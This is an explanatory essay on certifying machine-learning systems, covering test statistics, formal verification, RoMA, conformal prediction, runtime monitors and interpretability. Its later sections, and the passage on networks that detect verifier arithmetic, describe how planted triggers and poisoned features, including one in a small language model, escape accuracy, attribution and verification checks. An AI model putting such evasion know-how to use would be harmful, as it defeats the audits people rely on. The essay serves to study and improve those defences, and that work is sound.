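Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method avoids this problem. One proposed solution was to combine separately written programs. If two programs each fail once in about 32,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. Testing each program separately is feasible. But programmers may make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so their programs' failures may not be independent, and showing that joint failures are that rare takes the same 3 billion hours of testing.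 Two neural networks trained on the same images have the same problem.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini describe how little a failure-free test shows about future reliability. Someone who starts with no view about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure should put the probability of another m failure-free hours at t/(t + m). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million. A much stronger claim needs evidence besides the test, such as knowledge of how the system works.

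Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. By the same calculation, one death would raise the distance to about 435 million miles.

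Simulation removes part of the problem. A computer that processes 1,000 images a second needs only 35 days for 3 billion. But the images also have to represent real use. If a fraction w of real situations are unlike anything in the simulator, the system might fail in all of them, so the tests support only the limit

failure rate ≤ p + w

To claim a failure rate of one in a billion from simulated tests, the developer would have to know that the simulator leaves out less than one situation in a billion. Running more simulated tests can lower the bound on the failure rate in the situations the simulator covers, but it doesn't reduce the share of situations the simulator leaves out.

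### Proving a property from the weights

Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region, rather than testing a sample of inputs. For example, it can prove that a tiny network computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) never outputs more than 1 when x is between −1 and 1.

1. Look for a counterexample, meaning an x in that range with an output above 1.
2. Split the problem by whether each ReLU is on (its input is positive) or off. Within each case, the network is linear.
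3. If only the first ReLU is on, the output is x, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, the output is again x, which is now negative. At x = 0 both are off and the output is 0. Both can't be on at once.
4. No case contains a counterexample, so the property holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

Each ReLU in a network can be on or off, so a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. The paper's algorithm, also called Reluplex, often does much better in practice. It calculates limits on the input to each ReLU, and if those limits show that a ReLU is always on or always off, it doesn't need to check both cases. It often had to split only about 10% of the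 ReLUs into separate cases to settle the rest.

Reluplex was tested on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 networks of 300 ReLUs each, which together took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance, directions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

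| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice in similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
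| The advice is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 for each property | Four proved, one refuted, one no answer in time |

Engineers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. If those encounters were independent and none had failed, they would show a failure rate below 2 in a million, whereas a proof rules out every exception in the region it covers. The refuted property in the last row exposed an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix this. But a proof can't show that the property was the right one to prove. The 35 counterexamples arose because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice, which the researchers later judged acceptable, so the fault was in the property.

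The proofs were slow. The 41 in the first row took about 110 hours in total, and one of the single-network properties took 50 hours. Proof time also depended on the size of the region. For one input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 would not alter the advice, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

Verification also requires the weights, because they are the coefficients in the equations that the solver checks. An outsider who can only query the model can find a counterexample but can't prove that none exists.

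Tools have improved since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 3,618 verification tasks. The ACAS Xu networks, with 13,000 parameters each, are now among the smaller ones, and the largest network has 138 million. A network's inclusion in the contest doesn't mean that any tool solved its tasks. The two vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because the team that proposed them cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification easier.

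The 2026 contest also introduced a format that can describe two runs of a network in one property. This makes monotonicity requirements like the one in the braking example easier to state, and the organisers included 50 monotonicity tasks on ACAS Xu networks. But it does not help engineers state that the braking system detects every pedestrian, which would take a formula for recognising one. One set of tasks in the contest partly avoids this problem by attaching an image generator to the network. The generator turns a distance and four other numbers into a picture of a vehicle ahead, and the tool checks that the network's estimate of the distance stays close to the true one. A proof covers every picture the generator can make in the chosen range, but real pictures may differ from them.

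The verifier itself can be wrong. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network, but there is no such check for the answer that none exists. The contest therefore awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, did most of the work on the second-place tool over two months, under human direction.

The network in the proof also differs from the one in use, because most verifiers model it with exact real numbers, while computers round. In one common number format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, and 1 if it subtracts before adding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences in order or precision and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An honest developer's network is unlikely to contain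 such a trap, but rounding could still move its output across a decision boundary if the output is already very close. A proof should therefore cover the arithmetic of the computer that will run the network, or leave enough margin for rounding.

### Estimating rare failures from confidence scores

For a model that testers can only query, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) tries to estimate failure rates too low to count directly. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe these steps:

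1. Choose an input and a maximum size of change.
2. Make about 1,000 randomly altered copies within that limit.
3. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
4. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, replace each score s with (s^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to make the scores as close to normal as possible, and test again. If they still don't, stop and report a failure.
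5. Fit a normal curve and calculate how much of it lies above a threshold, such as 60% confidence in a wrong label.

For one image, the scores had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. About 4% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so the estimated robustness is about 96%.

At a failure rate of 4%, testers don't need the curve, because 1,000 copies would include about 40 failures. The curve matters only when failures are too rare to appear in the sample, where its shape is an assumption. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The threshold is now six standard deviations above the mean, and the curve gives a failure rate of one in a billion. But suppose the network also gives a confident wrong answer for one in 10,000 altered copies. A sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance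 of containing none of these, in which case the scores would look normal and RoMA would report one in a billion. The true rate would be 100,000 times higher. A direct count of the same 1,000 copies would support only an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000, and the true rate is below that limit.

The normality test can't guarantee the soundness of the result, although Levy and Katz write that it does. The test uses only the scores in the sample, and a sample of 1,000 rarely reaches much beyond three standard deviations. Passing it means only that the sample showed no clear departure from normality. Even if the scores were normal, the mean and standard deviation would be estimates, and with 1,000 copies their sampling error would turn "one in a billion" into a range of roughly 0.2 to 5 in a billion.

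In the RoMA experiments, the scores were normally distributed for fewer than 13% of 10,000 test images before the transformation. RoMA produced a result for about 90% of the images in one experiment and 82% in another. The average covers only those images, so it would be misleading if the others were unusually fragile.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extends the method to a whole category. It samples images from the category, discards those that the network misclassifies, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error. With 100 images for each of ten categories, the scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes. The tolerance was 5 percentage points, more than ten times the gap between the best and worst categories.

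Hoeffding's inequality also requires every score to fall within known limits. If those limits are 0 and 100%, 100 images are too few to guarantee a tolerance of 5 points with any confidence. The researchers instead set the limits at five standard deviations on either side of the mean, which again assumes a normal distribution. Their aeroplanes were also all Airbus A320s, so the highest score applies only to that type of aircraft.

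*Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compares RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that divides the input region into pieces until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe ones. On six small artificial models, the two methods differed by at most one percentage point. But the true failure rates were between 10.6% and 95%, and at those rates a simple count over 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by half a percentage point or less. The comparison therefore does not test RoMA's estimates of rare failures. Exact Count produced no answer within 24 hours for any of the five ACAS Xu networks tried, so RoMA's estimates of 97% to 99% for those networks could not be checked against it.

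### A certificate for a public failure limit

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose using RoMA and gRoMA to certify AI systems in two stages. First, a public authority sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of input changes the system must withstand. The developer then uses the tools to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate, and the system passes if the bound is below the acceptable rate.

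The first stage, setting a public limit on failures, is a good idea whatever method follows. Engineers can't calculate how many missed pedestrians a society should accept, and if nobody sets the limit in advance, a developer can choose one that the system already meets. A public limit also lets someone else repeat the test and challenge the certificate.

The claim that the second stage gives a "definitive" upper bound is much weaker, because the bound relies on the normality assumption where the sample can't be used to check it. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so that an unsafe system is certified. They also cite the comparison with Exact Count as evidence of accuracy. They present the ACAS Xu networks as small enough for exact counting, although Exact Count timed out on all five.

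If the scores are not normal, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of changes until they are, or testing every possible input. Narrowing the range can make the certificate less useful. For a language model, they give the example of testing substitutions of similar words instead of typing errors, because the scores are then more often normal. But the certificate would no longer cover typing errors, which users will still make.

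Their case study is a camera system for automatic braking with a limit of one failure in a billion hours. They divide the risk among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise:

total failure rate ≈ Σ (how often a condition occurs) × (failure rate in that condition)

The case study sets out a procedure and reports no measured failure rate. Three difficulties would arise for anyone who tried to carry it out:

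- The limit is per hour, but RoMA estimates failures per altered image. At ten images a second, one failure in a billion images could mean up to 36 in a million hours.
- The procedure starts from images that the network classifies correctly, so it leaves out every pedestrian that the system misses before anyone alters the image.
- Levy and Perl say that Hoeffding's inequality gives the required sample size for this limit at 99% confidence, but they do not give the figure. If scores can be anywhere from 0 to 1, it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, even if the measured failure rate is zero. A direct count without a failure would need 4.6 billion.

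An authority could keep the public limit and replace the second stage with a direct count. It would then have to set limits that testing can verify, such as 1 in 10,000, and look for other evidence where it needs more assurance.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not estimate how often a model is wrong. It lets the model give several answers, and uses labelled examples to decide how many it has to give for the right one to be among them at a chosen rate. It needs the model's scores but not its weights, and the scores can have any distribution. To include the right answer with probability at least 1 − α:

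1. Set aside n labelled examples that played no part in training.
2. Score each example as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 examples and α = 0.05, q is the 95th smallest score. The guarantee holds because, if the new example comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label.

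The argument requires the examples to be exchangeable, which means every order of the old and new examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

For the braking system, a developer could calibrate on pedestrians alone and brake whenever the prediction set includes "pedestrian". With 999 pedestrians and α = 0.001, q is the highest of the 999 scores. The car would brake whenever the network gave "pedestrian" a probability at least as high as the lowest it gave any pedestrian in the calibration set. The car would miss a new pedestrian with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000. If the network is poor, that threshold will be very low and the car will often brake unnecessarily, so the developer still has to test for that.

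The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new inputs. For one set of 99 calibration examples with α = 0.05, the true rate of including the correct label typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points. The guarantee is also an average over people. If 1% of pedestrians use wheelchairs, the system could miss all of them and still detect 95% overall, as long as it detected 96% of the rest. Calibrating separately for each group prevents this but requires enough examples from each.

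Guaranteeing a very low failure rate still takes an impractical number of labelled examples. If n is below 1/α − 1, the position in step 3 is beyond the last score, and the method has to return every label. A rate of one in a billion therefore requires almost a billion labelled examples. Levy and Perl mention conformal prediction as future research for cases where RoMA's normality assumption fails. It would remove that assumption but would not give them their limit of one in a billion.

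### When conditions change

Distribution shift affects these guarantees differently:

| Guarantee | Does it survive a change in how often familiar inputs occur? | Does it cover inputs outside the tested or stated range? |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in n tests | No | No |
| Formal proof | Yes | No |
| gRoMA's average for a category | No | No |
| Conformal prediction | No | No |

Suppose the braking system misses 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in dry weather and 1 in 100 in snow. If testers work only in summer, the system has a 74% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a miss. If it passes, they can correctly claim a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for summer. If a fifth of encounters in winter happen in snow, the miss rate rises to 1 in 480.

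A conformal threshold set in the summer has the same problem. If a fraction w of new inputs come from conditions missing from the calibration set, the guaranteed rate falls from 1 − α to (1 − w)(1 − α). If a fifth of encounters are in snow, a threshold calibrated to detect 99.9% of pedestrians is guaranteed to detect only about 80%. The true rate may be much better, but the calibration data can't show that. Developers who know how the mix of conditions has changed can give more weight to examples from conditions that have become more common, but this doesn't help with conditions they have never recorded.

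A proof covers every input in its region, rare or common, so it would still hold in snow if the region included snowy images. But it can stop being useful if the right answer changes. If aviation authorities changed the rules on which way to turn, the proofs about ACAS Xu would still be valid, but they would show that the networks follow the old rules.

Runtime monitoring tries to keep a system within the conditions for which it has a guarantee. A separate program checks the inputs during use and switches to a safer mode if they fall outside those conditions. Levy and Perl suggest that a car could respond to extreme weather with a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as stopping safely. If the monitor misses a fraction m of unfamiliar situations, and the safer mode never fails, then

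failure rate ≤ p + w × m

With p at 1 in 1,000 and w and m both at 1%, the limit is 1.1 in 1,000, compared with 11 in 1,000 without the monitor. For a total of one in a billion with the same w, the monitor could miss at most one unfamiliar situation in 10 million, and testers would need about 30 million such situations to show that.

Conditions that a sensor can measure, such as speed, light or rain, are fairly easy to monitor. A new kind of pedestrian is harder to recognise, and a monitor can make the system worse, as SMIRK's did when it rejected the construction worker. Conformal calibration can limit such false alarms. With 9,999 familiar pedestrians, a developer can set a threshold that wrongly flags, on average, at most 1 in 10,000 further familiar ones. This calibration does not measure how many unfamiliar inputs the monitor catches. Testers can measure that only on the unfamiliar inputs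 they have thought of.

Monitors can also count failures, but this is slow. If a system's failure rate doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the expected number in 3,000 encounters rises from three to six. An alarm set at seven failures would go off about 3% of the time if the rate had not changed, and would miss the doubling about 60% of the time. Counting also depends on someone finding out about each failure, which for a braking system may mean waiting for a collision.

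Engineers can combine these methods. For example, they could prove that small changes to an image never cancel the braking, count missed pedestrians in each group and use a monitor to enforce the limits on speed and light. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020 and found that researchers had mostly studied robustness, uncertainty and verification separately. Engineers who combine the methods also have to account for failures that the parts of the system share. If heavy snow hides pedestrians from the network and also makes the monitor misjudge the weather, multiplying their separate failure rates would make the system look much safer than it is.

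## Is testing enough without looking inside?

Even a large test can fail to show that a model is right for the wrong reasons, if those reasons lead to correct answers throughout the test data. Researchers disagree on the solution. Some want better tests, some want models that people can read, and others want explanations to count as evidence alongside the tests.

### The case for validation

Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still can't fully explain why lithium stabilises mood. Some treatments with convincing explanations have been worse. Surgeons used to remove as much breast tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed it was wrong.

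*“Just” accuracy?*, a paper on fairness in medicine, quotes London's 2019 remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing matters more than explanation. If an opaque model detects more disease than a readable one, choosing the readable one leaves some patients undiagnosed.

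Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, also put validation first, because they doubt that current explanation methods can support decisions about individual patients. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue for the same priority on philosophical grounds. On their view, called computational reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A doctor with enough evidence that a model is reliable can therefore be justified in believing its diagnosis without knowing how the model reached it.

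But a process's reliability depends on the class of cases considered, and each case belongs to many classes. The classifier of cats and dogs, for example, is 85% accurate on dogs and 90.7% accurate on the German mix of pets, and both figures could apply to the same photo of a dog. The narrowest class is usually the most relevant, but it has the fewest test cases. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and a doctor faces it whenever a patient is unlike most people in the validation study.

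The comparison with drugs is also imperfect. Every packet of aspirin contains the same molecule, whereas retraining a model can change its behaviour without changing its test score.

*“Just” accuracy?* raises a different objection, about decisions that allocate scarce resources. A patient refused an intensive-care bed may be owed a reason even if the model that refused it is very accurate. More testing can't answer this objection, and neither can an unfaithful explanation, which would give the patient a reason that played no part in the decision.

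Durán and Jongsma accept part of this criticism. They hold that a justified belief in a diagnosis does not by itself justify acting on it. In a 2025 review, Blackman finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical system that lacks an explanation.

Other papers defend post-hoc explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a clinician's working understanding of a model, make clinicians and models more accurate together, and help clinicians justify decisions. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) responds to critics who doubt that the methods are reliable enough to include in guidelines. The accuracy claim is the easiest to check, and the pooled trials give it little support.

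People who rely on testing and people who want to look inside the model disagree less than they seem to. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report of a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. Auditors have time to check whether an explanation is right, but a doctor with a patient waiting usually does not.

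### The case for readable models

Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use readable models instead. An explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be a readable model that could replace it, and any other explanation is sometimes wrong. Rudin also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful features. The heart-attack survey supports this view, since the readable model there was about as accurate as the best alternative.

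In a well-known case from medicine, reading a model could reveal a danger that testing would miss. Models trained to predict deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives, so testing on held-out records would have confirmed it. But a hospital that used such a model to decide who could safely go home would have sent away people who needed intensive care.

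London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which is different from predicting who can safely be sent home, and that hospitals should use a model only for decisions for which they have validated it. That is true, but validating the model for decisions to send people home would have meant sending some of them home. Someone who can read the model can find the problem without putting patients at risk. They still have to recognise it as a problem, and London warns that being able to read a model may lead people to mistake its associations for causes.

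Rudin's advice is harder to follow for text because, as Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes having a readable model make the decision and using the language model only to read and write. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from the claimant's letter. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by explicit probabilities, would then work out whether the claimant is eligible. The claimant could appeal against a particular fact or link.

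The proposal has no experimental results, and Leonelli describes the step from language to variables as unsolved. If the language model misreads "I leave my job in May" as "I have left my job", the network will reason correctly from a false premise. Still, the division would make testing easier, because anyone can check whether the system recorded the claimant's income correctly, even though nobody can fully specify a good answer to a letter.

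Another approach is to make the language model itself more readable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters built by Guide Labs. Its developers include Julius Adebayo, who led the randomisation tests of saliency maps.

The developers first built a list of more than 33,000 concepts and a program to label text with them. They then trained the model so that its internal state, just before it chooses a word, is a sum of concept directions plus a part that the labels don't cover. The score for each possible word is therefore also a sum:

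score = Σ (strength of concept × effect of concept on this word) + unlabelled part

Suppose the concept "medicine" has strength 2 and adds 1.2 per unit to the score for "dose", while "sport" has strength 0.5 and subtracts 0.4 per unit. If the unlabelled part adds 0.6, the score is 2.4 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.8. This breakdown is exact, and a user can change the output by raising or lowering a concept's strength.

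Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In their experiments, the penalty from the concept layer did not grow as computing power increased roughly a thousandfold. These are the company's own results, for a model far smaller than the leading ones.

The exact sum also covers only the last step. An ordinary transformer with billions of parameters still determines how strong each concept is. A user can see that "medicine" raised the score for "dose", but the sum does not show why "medicine" was active or whether that direction always matches its label. Steerling-8B is therefore more readable than a standard language model, but not in the way a short list of rules is.

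### A feature that never appears in the tests

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, prove that no measure can detect certain failures if it depends only on the test inputs, their correct labels and the model's outputs. Such measures include accuracy, calibration (whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies) and the coverage of conformal prediction sets.

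Their separation theorem needs only one extra feature. Let v be a fault code that no sensor happened to send during testing, and compare

f = 2a − 3b + 1

f′ = 2a − 3b + 1 + 8v

where both models answer "yes" if the result is above zero.

1. In the test data v is always 0, so f and f′ return the same output for every input.
2. Every measure in the class is therefore the same for both models.
3. An alarm based on such measures goes off equally often for f and f′, so its detection rate equals its false alarm rate.
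4. In use, v is sometimes 1. An input that scores −5 under f then scores 3 under f′, and the answer changes from "no" to "yes".

In a simulation with 12 features and a planted weight of 8, both models had 82.4% accuracy and 88.2% coverage. When the dormant feature became active, the compromised model's accuracy fell to 40.9%.

A second theorem covers features that are almost always zero. For these features, the measures differ slightly between the two models, and the difference shrinks as the feature becomes rarer. In the simulation, the gap in coverage stayed below half a percentage point until the feature's standard deviation reached 0.1. A yes-or-no feature has that standard deviation when it is present in about 1% of cases. A tester would probably miss the failure in the overall figures, but could find it easily by separately checking the cases where the feature is present.

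The theorem is correct, but its conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. Shakhovska and colleagues write that detecting the compromised model requires structural evidence, meaning evidence from its weights, gradients or internal activations. This holds only for testers who are limited to data like the test set. A tester who sets v to 1 needs only one query to find the extra 8, and the result is still behavioural evidence.

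Structural evidence can also miss the feature, depending on the method and on the shape of the extra term. The term 8 × ReLU(2v − 1), for example, also adds 0 when v is 0 and 8 when v is 1:

| Check | Extra term 8v | Extra term 8 × ReLU(2v − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any measure on the test data | Misses it | Misses it |
| SHAP or integrated gradients at v = 0, baseline v = 0 | Misses it (score 0) | Misses it (score 0) |
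| Gradient at v = 0 | Finds it (8) | Misses it (0) |
| One query with v = 1 | Finds it | Finds it |
| Reading the whole formula | Finds it | Finds it |

The proof uses average gradients over reference inputs in which every feature varies. Anyone who has such inputs can also query the model on them. Success in the table depends mostly on whether someone considers inputs with v = 1, rather than on whether they have the weights.

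Deliberate testing is limited because someone has to think of the feature to test. Trying each of 12 features takes a handful of queries. But if the trigger is a particular sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying a million a second would take about 3 million years. The theorem's practical warning still applies to a secret trigger like this. Shakhovska and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to the weights of closed models, for example through a secure facility, but access would help only if the auditors had a method for finding the trigger in the weights.

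### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying a model only for conditions in which it passes both a prediction test and an explanation test. They call this set of conditions the competence envelope. In their main experiments, a model passes if its coverage is at least 88% and

S = 1 − cosine similarity between its attribution profile and a reference profile

is at most 0.20. The profile summarises how much the model relies on each feature overall.

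They call 1 − S the explanation's fidelity, but it does not measure faithfulness in the usual sense. The weights (2, −3, 8) describe f′ perfectly, but their fidelity is only 0.41 because they differ from the trusted model's weights, (2, −3, 0). The test therefore detects that a model has changed, so an auditor can't use it without a trusted model for comparison.

One experiment used 30,066 messages from 11 Telegram channels that report on war. A simple linear model predicted from the text which messages people would forward most. When the model was trained on 2,400 messages from January, coverage fell from 93% on January's messages to about 82% on May's, while S stayed at 0.18. With less training data, S rose from 0.13 to 0.33, while coverage in January stayed above 90%. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that each test catches failures the other misses.

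Part of this result follows from the design, because S was calculated from the model's weights, which do not change when the model reads later messages. S therefore could not respond to drift. The explanation test also added little to predictions of the model's actual error on the Telegram data. Including it raised the share of variation explained from 74.8% to 75.5%, and adding any second measure to such a regression can raise that share slightly. On a second dataset, of Reddit posts about climate, the share rose more, from 56.9% to 67.2%.

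In the most relevant experiment, a simulated attacker added a rare phrase to some of the heavily forwarded messages in the training data, so the model learned to associate the phrase with popularity. Adding the phrase to an unpopular message could then make the model predict that the message would be popular.

| Popular training messages with the phrase | Accuracy on validation data | Coverage | S (limit 0.20) | Unpopular messages misclassified |
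|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 90% | 0.098 | 28% |
| 15% | 75% | 89% | 0.105 | 66% |
| 35% | 79% | 90% | 0.120 | 77% |
| 60% | 82% | 89% | 0.150 | 84% |
| 80% | 89% | 90% | 0.177 | 88% |

Coverage did not reveal the attack, and the rising accuracy suggested that the model was improving. S rose with the attack, which Shakhovska and colleagues take as support for certifying explanations. But S never reached the limit of 0.20, so the model would have passed the explanation test even when the attack succeeded 88% of the time. Most of the damage came early. At 15%, the attack's success had more than doubled, while S had barely changed.

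Validation accuracy tracked the attack about as well as S did, although the paper claims that only S tracked it. In the paper's table, the correlation with the attack's success is 0.79 for S and 0.80 for validation accuracy. An unexplained jump in accuracy would have been just as good a reason to investigate.

Looking at the weights was more useful than the summary score. Half of the 20 features whose importance rose most were fragments of the planted phrase. A person reading that list would probably have noticed the phrase, so the experiment supports letting people inspect a model more than it supports setting a numerical limit on S.

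The method failed on a language model. Shakhovska and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on the same task and planted a trigger phrase. With the phrase in 20% of one class of training examples, the attack succeeded 99% of the time and coverage on clean messages stayed between 88% and 90%. Integrated gradients on clean messages did not reveal the trigger either, because the phrase never appeared in them and so received no score. Even without an attack, S was at or above 0.20 for every amount of training data they tried, so the limit would have rejected clean models without identifying the poisoned ones.

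### Shortcuts that explanations exposed

Researchers have also used explanations to find shortcuts that nobody planted. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognised horses about as well as a neural network did. Heat maps for many horse pictures highlighted the lower-left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a photographer's source tag there. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the shortcut raised the test score.

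The heat maps only suggested that the classifier was using the tag, so the researchers edited the pictures to confirm it. When they removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horses, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks were almost perfect on held-out X-rays from the same sources as the training data, but did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. In the training data, many of the positive X-rays came from different sources than the negative ones, so anything that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. Saliency maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that technicians place on X-rays to mark left and right. When the researchers swapped these markers between positive and negative X-rays,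 the networks' outputs changed.

In both cases, the explanation suggested what to test, and a behavioural test confirmed the suspicion. The tests on X-rays from other hospitals also revealed that something was wrong before anyone knew the cause. An explanation used in this way doesn't have to be fully faithful, because a false lead only wastes a test.

These successes don't show how often explanations miss a shortcut, because researchers can only report the shortcuts they find. The tag and the markers were also easy to see in a heat map, unlike some cues in the planted-cue experiments.

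### Explanation as part of certification

Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, want to make such checks a formal part of certifying engineering systems. They compare explanation to a structural inspection, which examines how a bridge holds together as well as whether it has stood so far. Their proposal has three parts:

- Engineers compare explanations with known physics, such as conservation laws.
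- They put the model under unusual or extreme conditions and check whether its explanations remain stable.
- They treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is uncertain.

Physics gives engineers an independent standard for judging a model's reasons, which doctors and bank managers often lack. If a model predicts the load on a wing and its attributions suggest that the load depends on the aircraft's registration number, an engineer knows without test data that this is wrong. Vinuesa and colleagues also expect a model that respects known mechanisms to generalise better to conditions outside its training data.

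However, the first check tests the model only if the explanation is faithful. An unfaithful explanation can make a sound model appear to break a physical law or an unsound one appear to respect it. Vinuesa and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can be illusory and call for separate tests of faithfulness. The other two checks have a related weakness. An explanation that ignores the model's later layers may still be very stable under stress. Equally accurate networks can also produce quite different attributions, as the ones trained on heart recordings did, so engineers would need to know how much inconsistency is normal before treating it as a warning.

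The proposal is a perspective article and does not report a certification trial. Its closest evidence comes from work on controlling turbulent flow. Researchers used SHAP to identify which structures in the flow mattered most, then trained a controller to weaken them. This reduced drag more than training the controller to reduce drag directly. The researchers could measure the drag without SHAP, so the result is a stronger test of the explanation than an expert's opinion that it is plausible. A certifier could ask for the same kind of evidence by requiring developers to use an explanation to predict how the model will behave in new conditions, then checking those predictions.

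### Reading the internals of a network

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out which internal computations produce a network's outputs. A post-hoc attribution scores the inputs, whereas this research looks for the steps in between. A common procedure for language models is:

1. Record the network's internal activations on a large amount of text.
2. Train a second network to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set.
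3. Label each feature by looking at the text that activates it most.
4. Trace which features influence one another, and the output, for one prompt.
5. Change a feature inside the original network and check whether the output changes as predicted.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The fifth step makes this stronger evidence than a heat map because it changes part of the proposed mechanism and checks whether the answer changes as expected.

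In the same work, Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The features come from a simplified replacement for the network, and in a companion paper, the best replacement predicted the same next word as the original only about half the time. Their tracing also did not explain why the model attends to some earlier words and not others.

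Madsen and colleagues make a more general criticism. A feature can help reconstruct a network's activations without being a real unit of its computation, and a probe that finds some information in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. They cite Méloux and colleagues (2025), who studied networks small enough to search thoroughly. Several circuits could reproduce the behaviour of one such network, and one circuit could have several interpretations. A convincing account of a mechanism may therefore be one of many that fit the evidence.

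Tracing one prompt at a time can miss a trigger, just as running integrated gradients on clean messages can. If no prompt contains the trigger, the features it would activate stay off and don't appear in the trace. Finding them would require searching the network for features that ordinary text never activates, and then working out what they do.

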